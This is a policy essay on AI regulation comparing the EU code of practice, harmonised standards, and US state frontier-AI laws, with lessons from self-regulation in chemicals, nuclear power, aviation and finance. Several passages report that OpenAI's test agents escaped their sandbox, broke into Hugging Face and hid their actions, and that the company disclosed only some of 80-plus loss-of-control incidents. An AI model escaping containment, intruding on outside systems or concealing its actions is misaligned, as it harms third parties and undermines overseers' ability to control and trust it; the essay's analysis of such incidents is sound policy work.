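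The experts draft by consensus, and the national bodies then comment and vote, with larger countries' votes counting for more. When the Commission requests a standard, EU law reserves the key decisions for national bodies, so a multinational cannot vote in its own name. It can still shape the text through its experts, who may sit in several countries' delegations if it has offices there. European organisations for consumers, workers and small businesses can take part with EU funding, but they have no vote.

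Some national bodies charge for a seat on their committees. The time required is a bigger burden than the fees, since an expert may need to attend meetings for years.

In May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline by a wide margin. It had hoped to reuse international standards, but many of these help an organisation manage risks to itself, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Experts also had to agree on tests for qualities, such as robustness, that nobody had standardised before. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowing publication without a final vote if the earlier vote was favourable. The faster process gives outsiders fewer chances to object.

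A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the code, which only helps a company demonstrate compliance. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply, so an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. For some biometric systems, following the standards in full lets a provider assess its own product instead of hiring an outside body. Company experts who help write a standard therefore help define their employers' legal protection. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that industry's part in setting standards and the discretion the Act leaves to providers could together weaken the limits on AI agents.

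The presumption applies only after the Commission has assessed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal. The Commission can also write its own specifications if no suitable standard appears.

### Which features limited industry's control?

| | Code of practice | Standards from JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Experts whom the AI Office appointed | Experts from national delegations, many of them company staff |
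| Who votes | Nobody; the chairs decide | National standards bodies |
| Public access | Anyone could read the drafts and can read the final text for free | Readers usually have to pay for the finished standard |
| Legal effect | Helps a company show that it complies | Presumption that the company complies |
| Delay | About ten weeks | More than a year |

The independent chairs probably did the most to limit companies' control. Developers resisted outside evaluation, but the chairs made it the default. A few determined company experts could have held up the same provision for months in a committee that works by consensus. But the chairs' independence did not settle every dispute in the public's favour, as the copyright measures show. The chairs also knew that politicians wanted a text the large companies would sign.

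Publishing the drafts also helped. Campaigners could compare a lobby paper with two versions of the text and see that discrimination had changed category, which gave them and several members of the European Parliament a specific change to protest. It is not certain that their protests caused the partial reversal, but without public drafts the protesters would have learned of the change only when it was final.

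The Act put companies that refused at a disadvantage, and the Commission may not have made full use of that leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could have adopted a stricter code without the companies' signatures and made it the official standard for everyone. Instead, it sought their signatures, which gave companies back some of the bargaining power the Act had taken away.

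In JTC 21, national voting and the Commission's final check limit what companies can get through, but both come after experts have written the draft. Delay also benefits companies, intended or not. The EU postponed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months when the standards ran late. The code was late too, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule, so developers had nothing to gain from slow drafting.

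The AI Office could have easily fixed the weakest part of the code's drafting process by publishing the workshop minutes it had promised and sending every late draft to all participants on the same day. It can still do something similar with the taskforce it chairs, which signatories set up to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Publishing minutes of those meetings would let outsiders see whether companies are now using interpretation of the code to win concessions they failed to get in the text.

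## What changes when the law enforces a company's own safety rules?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require each large developer to write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it, whereas the EU convened experts to write a common code. Under the state laws, a developer decides what to promise in its framework but risks a fine if it breaks those promises. Companies never risked fines for breaking the promises they made at the White House or in Seoul.

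### Regulating the plan

Regulators usually tell companies either which methods to use or what results to achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another approach, in which a company must identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and carry out the plan. This leaves the decisions to the people who know most about the risks. Companies may also be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves, and they can try better methods without waiting for a regulator.

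US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal most bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to write a plan that lists the hazards at every stage of production, identifies the points where the plant can control them and sets a limit for each point. Plants must also keep records. Each plant chooses its own limits. Inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, check all the records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its plan is good.

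Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well when companies differ a lot from each other and regulators struggle to measure results. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. A method that suits one developer may not suit another, and no official can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

When results are hard to measure, it is hard to tell a good plan from one that only reads well. Meat inspectors can test the meat, and a plant whose meat makes people ill will lose customers. If a company gains little from following its plan and nobody can check the outcome, it may produce only paperwork. The state AI laws give officials no power to take samples, and they set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. There is also little research on this approach. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, noted that regulators were using it more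 and more, but that relatively few empirical studies existed.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further. Besides requiring developers to write a safety plan, it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to handle the issue. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and the company then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

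When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked for more evidence and objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. He turned to a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025. The new bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

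Companies lobbied on SB 53 too. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Under the final law, signing the EU code does not count as compliance, though the state may accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. A draft from the summer of 2025 included audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them in September. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

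His objection about model size does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The more important difference is probably that SB 53 does not forbid the release of any model.

Much the same thing happened in New York. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. The governor signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the act's text with language close to California's. Both states dropped the limit on the models themselves but kept the requirement that companies follow their own plans.

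Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and became law in July 2026. OpenAI supported the bill and industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

### The three laws compared

This comparison follows the statutes as they appear in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

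| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty and fines apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it handles the same ten topics | Same as California |
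| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle serious risks | None in this law | For staff who handle serious risks |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
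| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The ten topics include how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The company must describe its approach to each, but no state sets a minimum standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often companies test, and whether the planned response includes deleting a model's weights or only pausing development. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore have different legal duties.

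All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

California and Illinois both require an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites these requirements as evidence that Illinois protects whistleblowers more strongly. In a lawsuit under California's law, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

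### What counts as an incident

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but KQED reports that it did not require OpenAI to tell the state. An event generally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage.

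A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reads the second condition as excluding the kind of test OpenAI ran. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The state could argue that agents that hid their actions fit the definition, but it would still have to prove the higher risk of catastrophe.

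New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not have settled the question. In all three states, the reports are exempt from public records laws. The public will get only yearly summaries without company names, starting with California's in 2027.

### A developer crosses its own vague threshold

Suppose a company's safety framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that gives beginners "meaningful" help with biological weapons. In a trial, 20% of beginners complete a set of planning tasks without the model and 45% with it. The company decides that the improvement is not meaningful and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. A rival gets the same results and also releases its model with ordinary safeguards, but its framework promised stronger ones if the difference reached 20 percentage points.

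The rival has clearly broken its framework, since the difference was 25 points. The state needs only the framework, the test results and a description of the safeguards.

To fine the first company, California would have to prove that the help was meaningful. The best evidence would be internal, such as messages in which staff agreed the model had crossed the threshold, or an earlier case in which the company treated a smaller difference as meaningful. If the company had publicly claimed to be following its framework, the state could also call that claim misleading, but the company would reply that it had made a reasonable judgement in good faith. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as breaking a framework under SB 53 is still legally unclear.

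The state could instead argue that the framework itself is defective, because the law requires companies to describe how they define and assess thresholds. New York would have a stronger case, since its law requires a description "in detail". Its new AI office can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. A company could still comply by describing a very lax threshold in detail.

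From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would see the unredacted test results and have to report any material departure from the company's framework. That makes it harder for the company to hide what its staff thought. But the auditor would also have to decide what "meaningful" means, and the report only has to state whether the company has "substantially complied".

A developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, and it can also change its promise later. All three laws give a company 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. Nothing in them clearly stops a company from raising a threshold, releasing a model the next day and publishing the change weeks later. However, the company must publish a report at release summarising its risk assessment and what it did to follow its framework, which would make this awkward.

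Developers have reasons to keep their safety rules precise. Those that signed the EU's code must give the AI Office a framework that meets specific criteria, and many would rather maintain one document than two. Business customers may also want firm commitments. To remove the advantage of vague rules, a state could require companies to specify a test and a result for every threshold, while still letting them choose both.

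### Are the fines large enough to matter?

A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to these fines, which takes in just over $500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, or $3 million about every four minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be more than $12 billion for Alphabet, over 4,000 times the $3 million fine.

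If the state detects one breach in five, a $3 million fine deters only breaches that save less than $600,000, and a breach that avoids delaying a major model by even a few days could save far more than that. The total fine could be higher if a court found many separate violations, but the laws don't specify how to count them. A company might worry more about a public finding that it broke its own safety rules than about the fine.

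No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI disputed this. The group could not sue for the penalty because only the attorney general can.

### California sues OpenAI

California's main case against a frontier developer relies on older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

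Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the community shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

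OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company pointed to its technical reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each entity would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted each person who received a misleading statement, and a million people did, each would owe $2.5 billion. The old consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53.

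Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. That allegation, too, would be harder to make against a company that had promised less. His nuisance claim does not depend on those promises, because it concerns the danger OpenAI created. If that claim succeeds, vague wording will protect developers less than it does under SB 53.

A group of 15 states is also pressing OpenAI for answers about the break-in, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

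Private plaintiffs can also cite SB 53, but they must sue under another law and cannot collect SB 53's penalties. One option is the Unfair Competition Law, but it requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which excludes most people whose complaint is that a company exposed them to a risk. The New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right to sue.

### The first compulsory audits

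Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move "from transparency to verification". A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators clarified these requirements after the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepted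 from Anthropic, would count.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. For security reasons, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state receives the same redacted copy, so officials may have to use their general investigative powers to find out what the developer removed.

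The audit has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards, but work on standards for frontier AI risks has barely begun. TechNet, a trade association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is reasonable, but officials and the companies themselves would also have to make such judgments. Auditors check only whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, and not whether a model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

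The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, but it can hire someone more lenient the following year, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. The law has no penalty for a careless audit. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee auditors. Illinois could reduce the pressure on auditors without waiting for Congress by choosing them itself and charging developers for the cost, as it will for the rest of the law's administration.

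## What does self-regulation in other industries show?

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire auditors who check them partly against safety rules the developers wrote themselves. US chemical companies have had a similar arrangement since 2005, and economists have measured its effect on pollution and accidents. Other industries have tried stronger versions, in which inspectors come from other companies or a public regulator approves the rules.

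### Chemicals: codes without penalties

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so the accident hurt them all. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

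The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but it chose its own target, and using less office paper could count. Each company assessed itself every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

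In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. US law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

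The companies that joined already polluted more than their peers, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test, which relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to conclude that the programme slowed its members' improvement, though they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

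The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so its members could truthfully have advertised great progress. But the comparison with non-members suggests that the programme was not the reason. King and Lenox also offer a more favourable interpretation, that the programme drew attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. The early programme may have done better on accidents, with estimates for the same years ranging from about 0.7 to 3 fewer per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. That would make sense, because an explosion damages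 the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

The industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leadership, planning penalties and bringing in outside auditors. King's Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, describes early signs that these changes had helped. Later studies do not support his optimism about the audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

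One likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its emissions, not whether the emissions are low. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Those figures include no comparison with non-members. The Illinois audits could have the same weakness, because they do not test whether a model is safe.

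### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict public ones, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

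INPO inspects each site about every two years. An inspection takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. About a third of the twenty or so inspectors are permanent staff, and another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest join for that inspection only and cannot come from the utility that owns the plant. The inspectors watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, engineering and training. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

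INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. When the oil spill commission wrote its report, about 40% of sites had a 1 and most of the others had a 2. A 5 means a shutdown, and by then INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a private meeting during a yearly conference, INPO's president tells the utilities' chief executives every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot.

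Poor grades also make insurance more expensive. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with top grades and would probably stop covering a utility that left INPO. In 2011 the insurer could see the ratings only at INPO's office. It now gets copies of the inspection reports, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems.

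The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, by inspecting plants itself and closing them if necessary. From December 1984 INPO reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. It sent letters and more inspectors, but the company did not do enough. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO alone could not make the company solve a problem its inspectors had found more than two years before the shutdown.

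Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure have fallen a great deal since the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the evidence is weaker than in chemicals because every nuclear utility belonged, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The public regulator also tightened its own rules after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders cannot easily check these criticisms because INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential. That confidentiality may also be why utilities are willing to be frank with it.

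### Offshore oil: a lobbyist that wrote the standards

INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because that could make it look less objective. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote drilling standards, many of which the US government adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet.

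In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused the largest oil spill in US waters. The cement meant to seal the well had failed, and federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing such cement. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and other European countries required companies to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, had spent years opposing a similar requirement in the United States.

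### Securities: how FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much more legal power than the chemical or oil associations. A 1938 law allowed private associations to regulate stockbrokers, and FINRA took its present form in 2007, when two older self-regulators merged. Almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong, and more than 3,000 do. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members.

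FINRA must submit draft rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, which invites comments and decides whether to approve them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. FINRA examines firms, fines them, and suspends or bars individual brokers. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time. It can also expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business because membership is compulsory.

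A firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Courts are likely to demand more public control over private bodies that have more power to harm their members.

FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz used public data to identify a pricing pattern that the NASD had missed or ignored. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks they almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had given dealers too much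 influence and failed to enforce its rules. As part of the changes the SEC required, the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and the SEC, which supervises it, both failed to stop Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in 2008. FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD, had regularly examined his brokerage firm. His fake investment accounts were part of an advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction, but a review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had come across suspicious facts and should have pursued them. The SEC had received repeated warnings about Madoff. FINRA's review also found that at least five sources had warned the NASD about Allen Stanford, who ran a separate fraud of about $7 billion.

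The electricity industry has an arrangement like FINRA's. After a major blackout in 2003, Congress let an industry association write and enforce reliability standards for the grid, subject to a federal commission's approval. An opinion article from the think tank CEPA recommends the same model for AI, with strong oversight and a role for civil society. Congress would have to pass a law to set this up.

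### Aviation: Boeing's engineers as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The oil spill commission called this a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

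In 2009 the FAA gave Boeing more control over the Boeing employees who represented the agency. Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers instead of directly to the FAA. About 1,500 people at Boeing took part in this arrangement, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a single faulty sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld an important test result from the FAA. One of Boeing's pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". The safety analysis assumed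 that pilots would react within four seconds.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without sending the FAA any certification documents that described the change. Some FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decide how much training airline pilots need. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and victims' families.

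The FAA had all the formal authority it needed over the Boeing 737 MAX, including the power to keep it on the ground, but it relied on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design deserved attention. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the employees Boeing selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Congress also made manufacturers disclose details of systems like MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software.

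### Multi-stakeholder bodies outside AI

Multi-stakeholder bodies also set standards for products such as palm oil, diamonds and clothing. In 2020 MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, reviewed 40 of these bodies after studying them for a decade. It concluded that they could be useful for learning and building trust but had not held companies to account or protected people's rights. Only 13% had representatives of affected people, such as workers or local residents, on their governing boards. These findings concern how the bodies work more than what they achieved, because few had collected good evidence of their effects.

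The Global Network Initiative goes further than the Partnership on AI because it has outsiders assess its members. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and several human rights groups founded it in 2008 to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand user data or the removal of content. An assessor from an approved list examines a company's policies and a sample of real cases. The board, which includes campaigners, academics and investors as well as companies, reads the confidential report and votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the initiative's principles.

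Every company passed in the four rounds of assessment published up to 2022. They may all have deserved to, but the public sees only a summary, and "good-faith efforts" is an easy test to pass. Companies can also withhold information from assessors for legal reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in 2013 after the Snowden leaks about US surveillance, objecting that the law had prevented companies from telling the initiative about the government's demands.

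### What separates the successes from the failures?

Companies regulate themselves more seriously when an accident at one would damage the reputation of all. But a shared reputation is not enough, because each company would like the others to do the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this free riding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies share a reputation. A safety effort costs a company 3 and earns public trust worth 10, which all ten share equally. A company that makes the effort gains only 1 from it, a net loss of 2. If all ten make the effort, each ends up 7 better off, but any one of them could gain another 2 by stopping. To prevent this, the penalty for stopping must be more than 2, after allowing for the chance of escaping it. A company prominent enough to receive 40% of the benefit would gain 4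 from an effort that costs it 3, so it would make the effort without any penalty. King and Lenox make this point about DuPont, one of the largest chemical companies.

King and Lenox also point out that chemical companies were protecting their reputation, not clean air or water, and could do so partly through public relations. The lobster fishers King describes in his essay, at Port Lincoln in Australia, had a stronger reason to restrain themselves. They agreed to lower catch limits and earned more because the lobsters multiplied.

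| Case | Would one failure hurt all members? | Can outsiders measure results? | Who inspects? | Penalties | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes | Yes, from compulsory pollution reports | The company; outside auditors since 2005 | Expulsion, unused in its first decade | Not part of the programme |
| INPO | Yes | Partly, from shutdowns and radiation exposure | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Poor grades before peers, higher premiums, suspension | Inspects plants and can close them |
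| American Petroleum Institute | Yes | Yes, from deaths and blowouts | Not the institute | None for weak safety | Adopted the institute's standards |
| FINRA | Partly | Partly; fraud can stay hidden for years | FINRA | Fines, bans and expulsion | Approves rules and hears appeals |
| Boeing and the FAA | Partly | Crashes are visible but rare | Boeing employees on the FAA's behalf | The FAA can refuse approval | Strong powers, but relied on Boeing's account |
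| Global Network Initiative | Weakly | Rarely | Outside assessors | Suspension or removal | None |

INPO is the only case with a strong entry in nearly every column, and its record is probably the best. But six cases cannot show which condition matters most, because INPO also had few members, which ran similar plants and hardly competed. The failures do show that neither outside inspection nor legal powers are enough on their own. Responsible Care added outside inspection without any detectable benefit, and the FAA's legal powers did not stop Boeing from hiding a dangerous design.

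King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Rivals may punish each other for competitive reasons, and antitrust law limits what an association can do to its members, so the penalties have to come from outside. The outsiders also need good information, because they can't penalize a breach that nobody detects. The FAA was an outsider but poorly informed about MCAS. INPO's inspectors were well informed, and the regulator could act on what they found.

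A public authority that stays in the background can make matters worse by giving others a false sense of security. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly underestimated how much falling house prices could hurt them, the SEC ended the programme and its chairman called it "fundamentally flawed".

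### Does frontier AI meet these conditions?

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry. But AI developers also compete for customers, which nuclear utilities mostly did not, so a minor accident at one developer might send its customers to another. A disaster would probably hurt all of them, but it may be too late to start self-regulating then.

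Outsiders can measure very little of AI developers' safety performance. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every sizeable plant report its toxic releases, whether or not it belonged to the programme. No public record shows how often each developer's agents escape their restrictions or its safeguards fail. California's yearly incident summaries will not provide this record because they will not name companies.

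Inspection looks more achievable. There are only a few leading developers, and METR has shown that outsiders can work inside them for weeks. Copying INPO's loaned inspectors would be harder, because an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see valuable trade secrets. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator raised the same problem when the oil industry considered an INPO of its own. Permanent inspectors who are barred from returning to a developer for some years would reduce the risk, though perhaps few good engineers would accept such a job.

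AI oversight in the United States is weakest on penalties and public authority. No federal agency can close a data centre or stop a release the way the nuclear regulator closed the Peach Bottom power plant, and state laws mostly enforce promises that developers chose to make. The EU can order changes and impose large fines, but its small staff would have to avoid the FAA's mistake of letting companies decide which issues deserve attention.

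Insurers could provide some of the missing pressure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that the leading developers form a joint insurer for catastrophic risks, much as nuclear utilities did. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. He expects this to require a legal mandate, and he wants to bar any developer from meeting it with an insurer that it alone owns. An insurer would struggle to price disasters that have never happened and could not pay for the worst of them.

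### Can self-regulation help a young industry mature?

Some legal scholars argue that self-regulation has benefits beyond limiting harm. In a new industry, governments may lack the knowledge or the will to write rules, and private standards can give companies enough certainty to invest. These standards can also apply across borders and help separate inventions work together. For example, volunteer engineers, many of whom work for technology companies, have written the internet's technical standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force since 1986. Anyone can join the discussions and read the standards for free, and following them is voluntary.

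Companies follow voluntary internet standards because a computer that ignores them cannot communicate with the others, so a company that departs from a standard mostly hurts itself. Skipping an expensive safety test, by contrast, may save a company money and let it release its product sooner, while other people bear most of the risk. Internet engineers agreed on how to deliver email, but for decades that agreement did not stop companies from selling software with serious security flaws.

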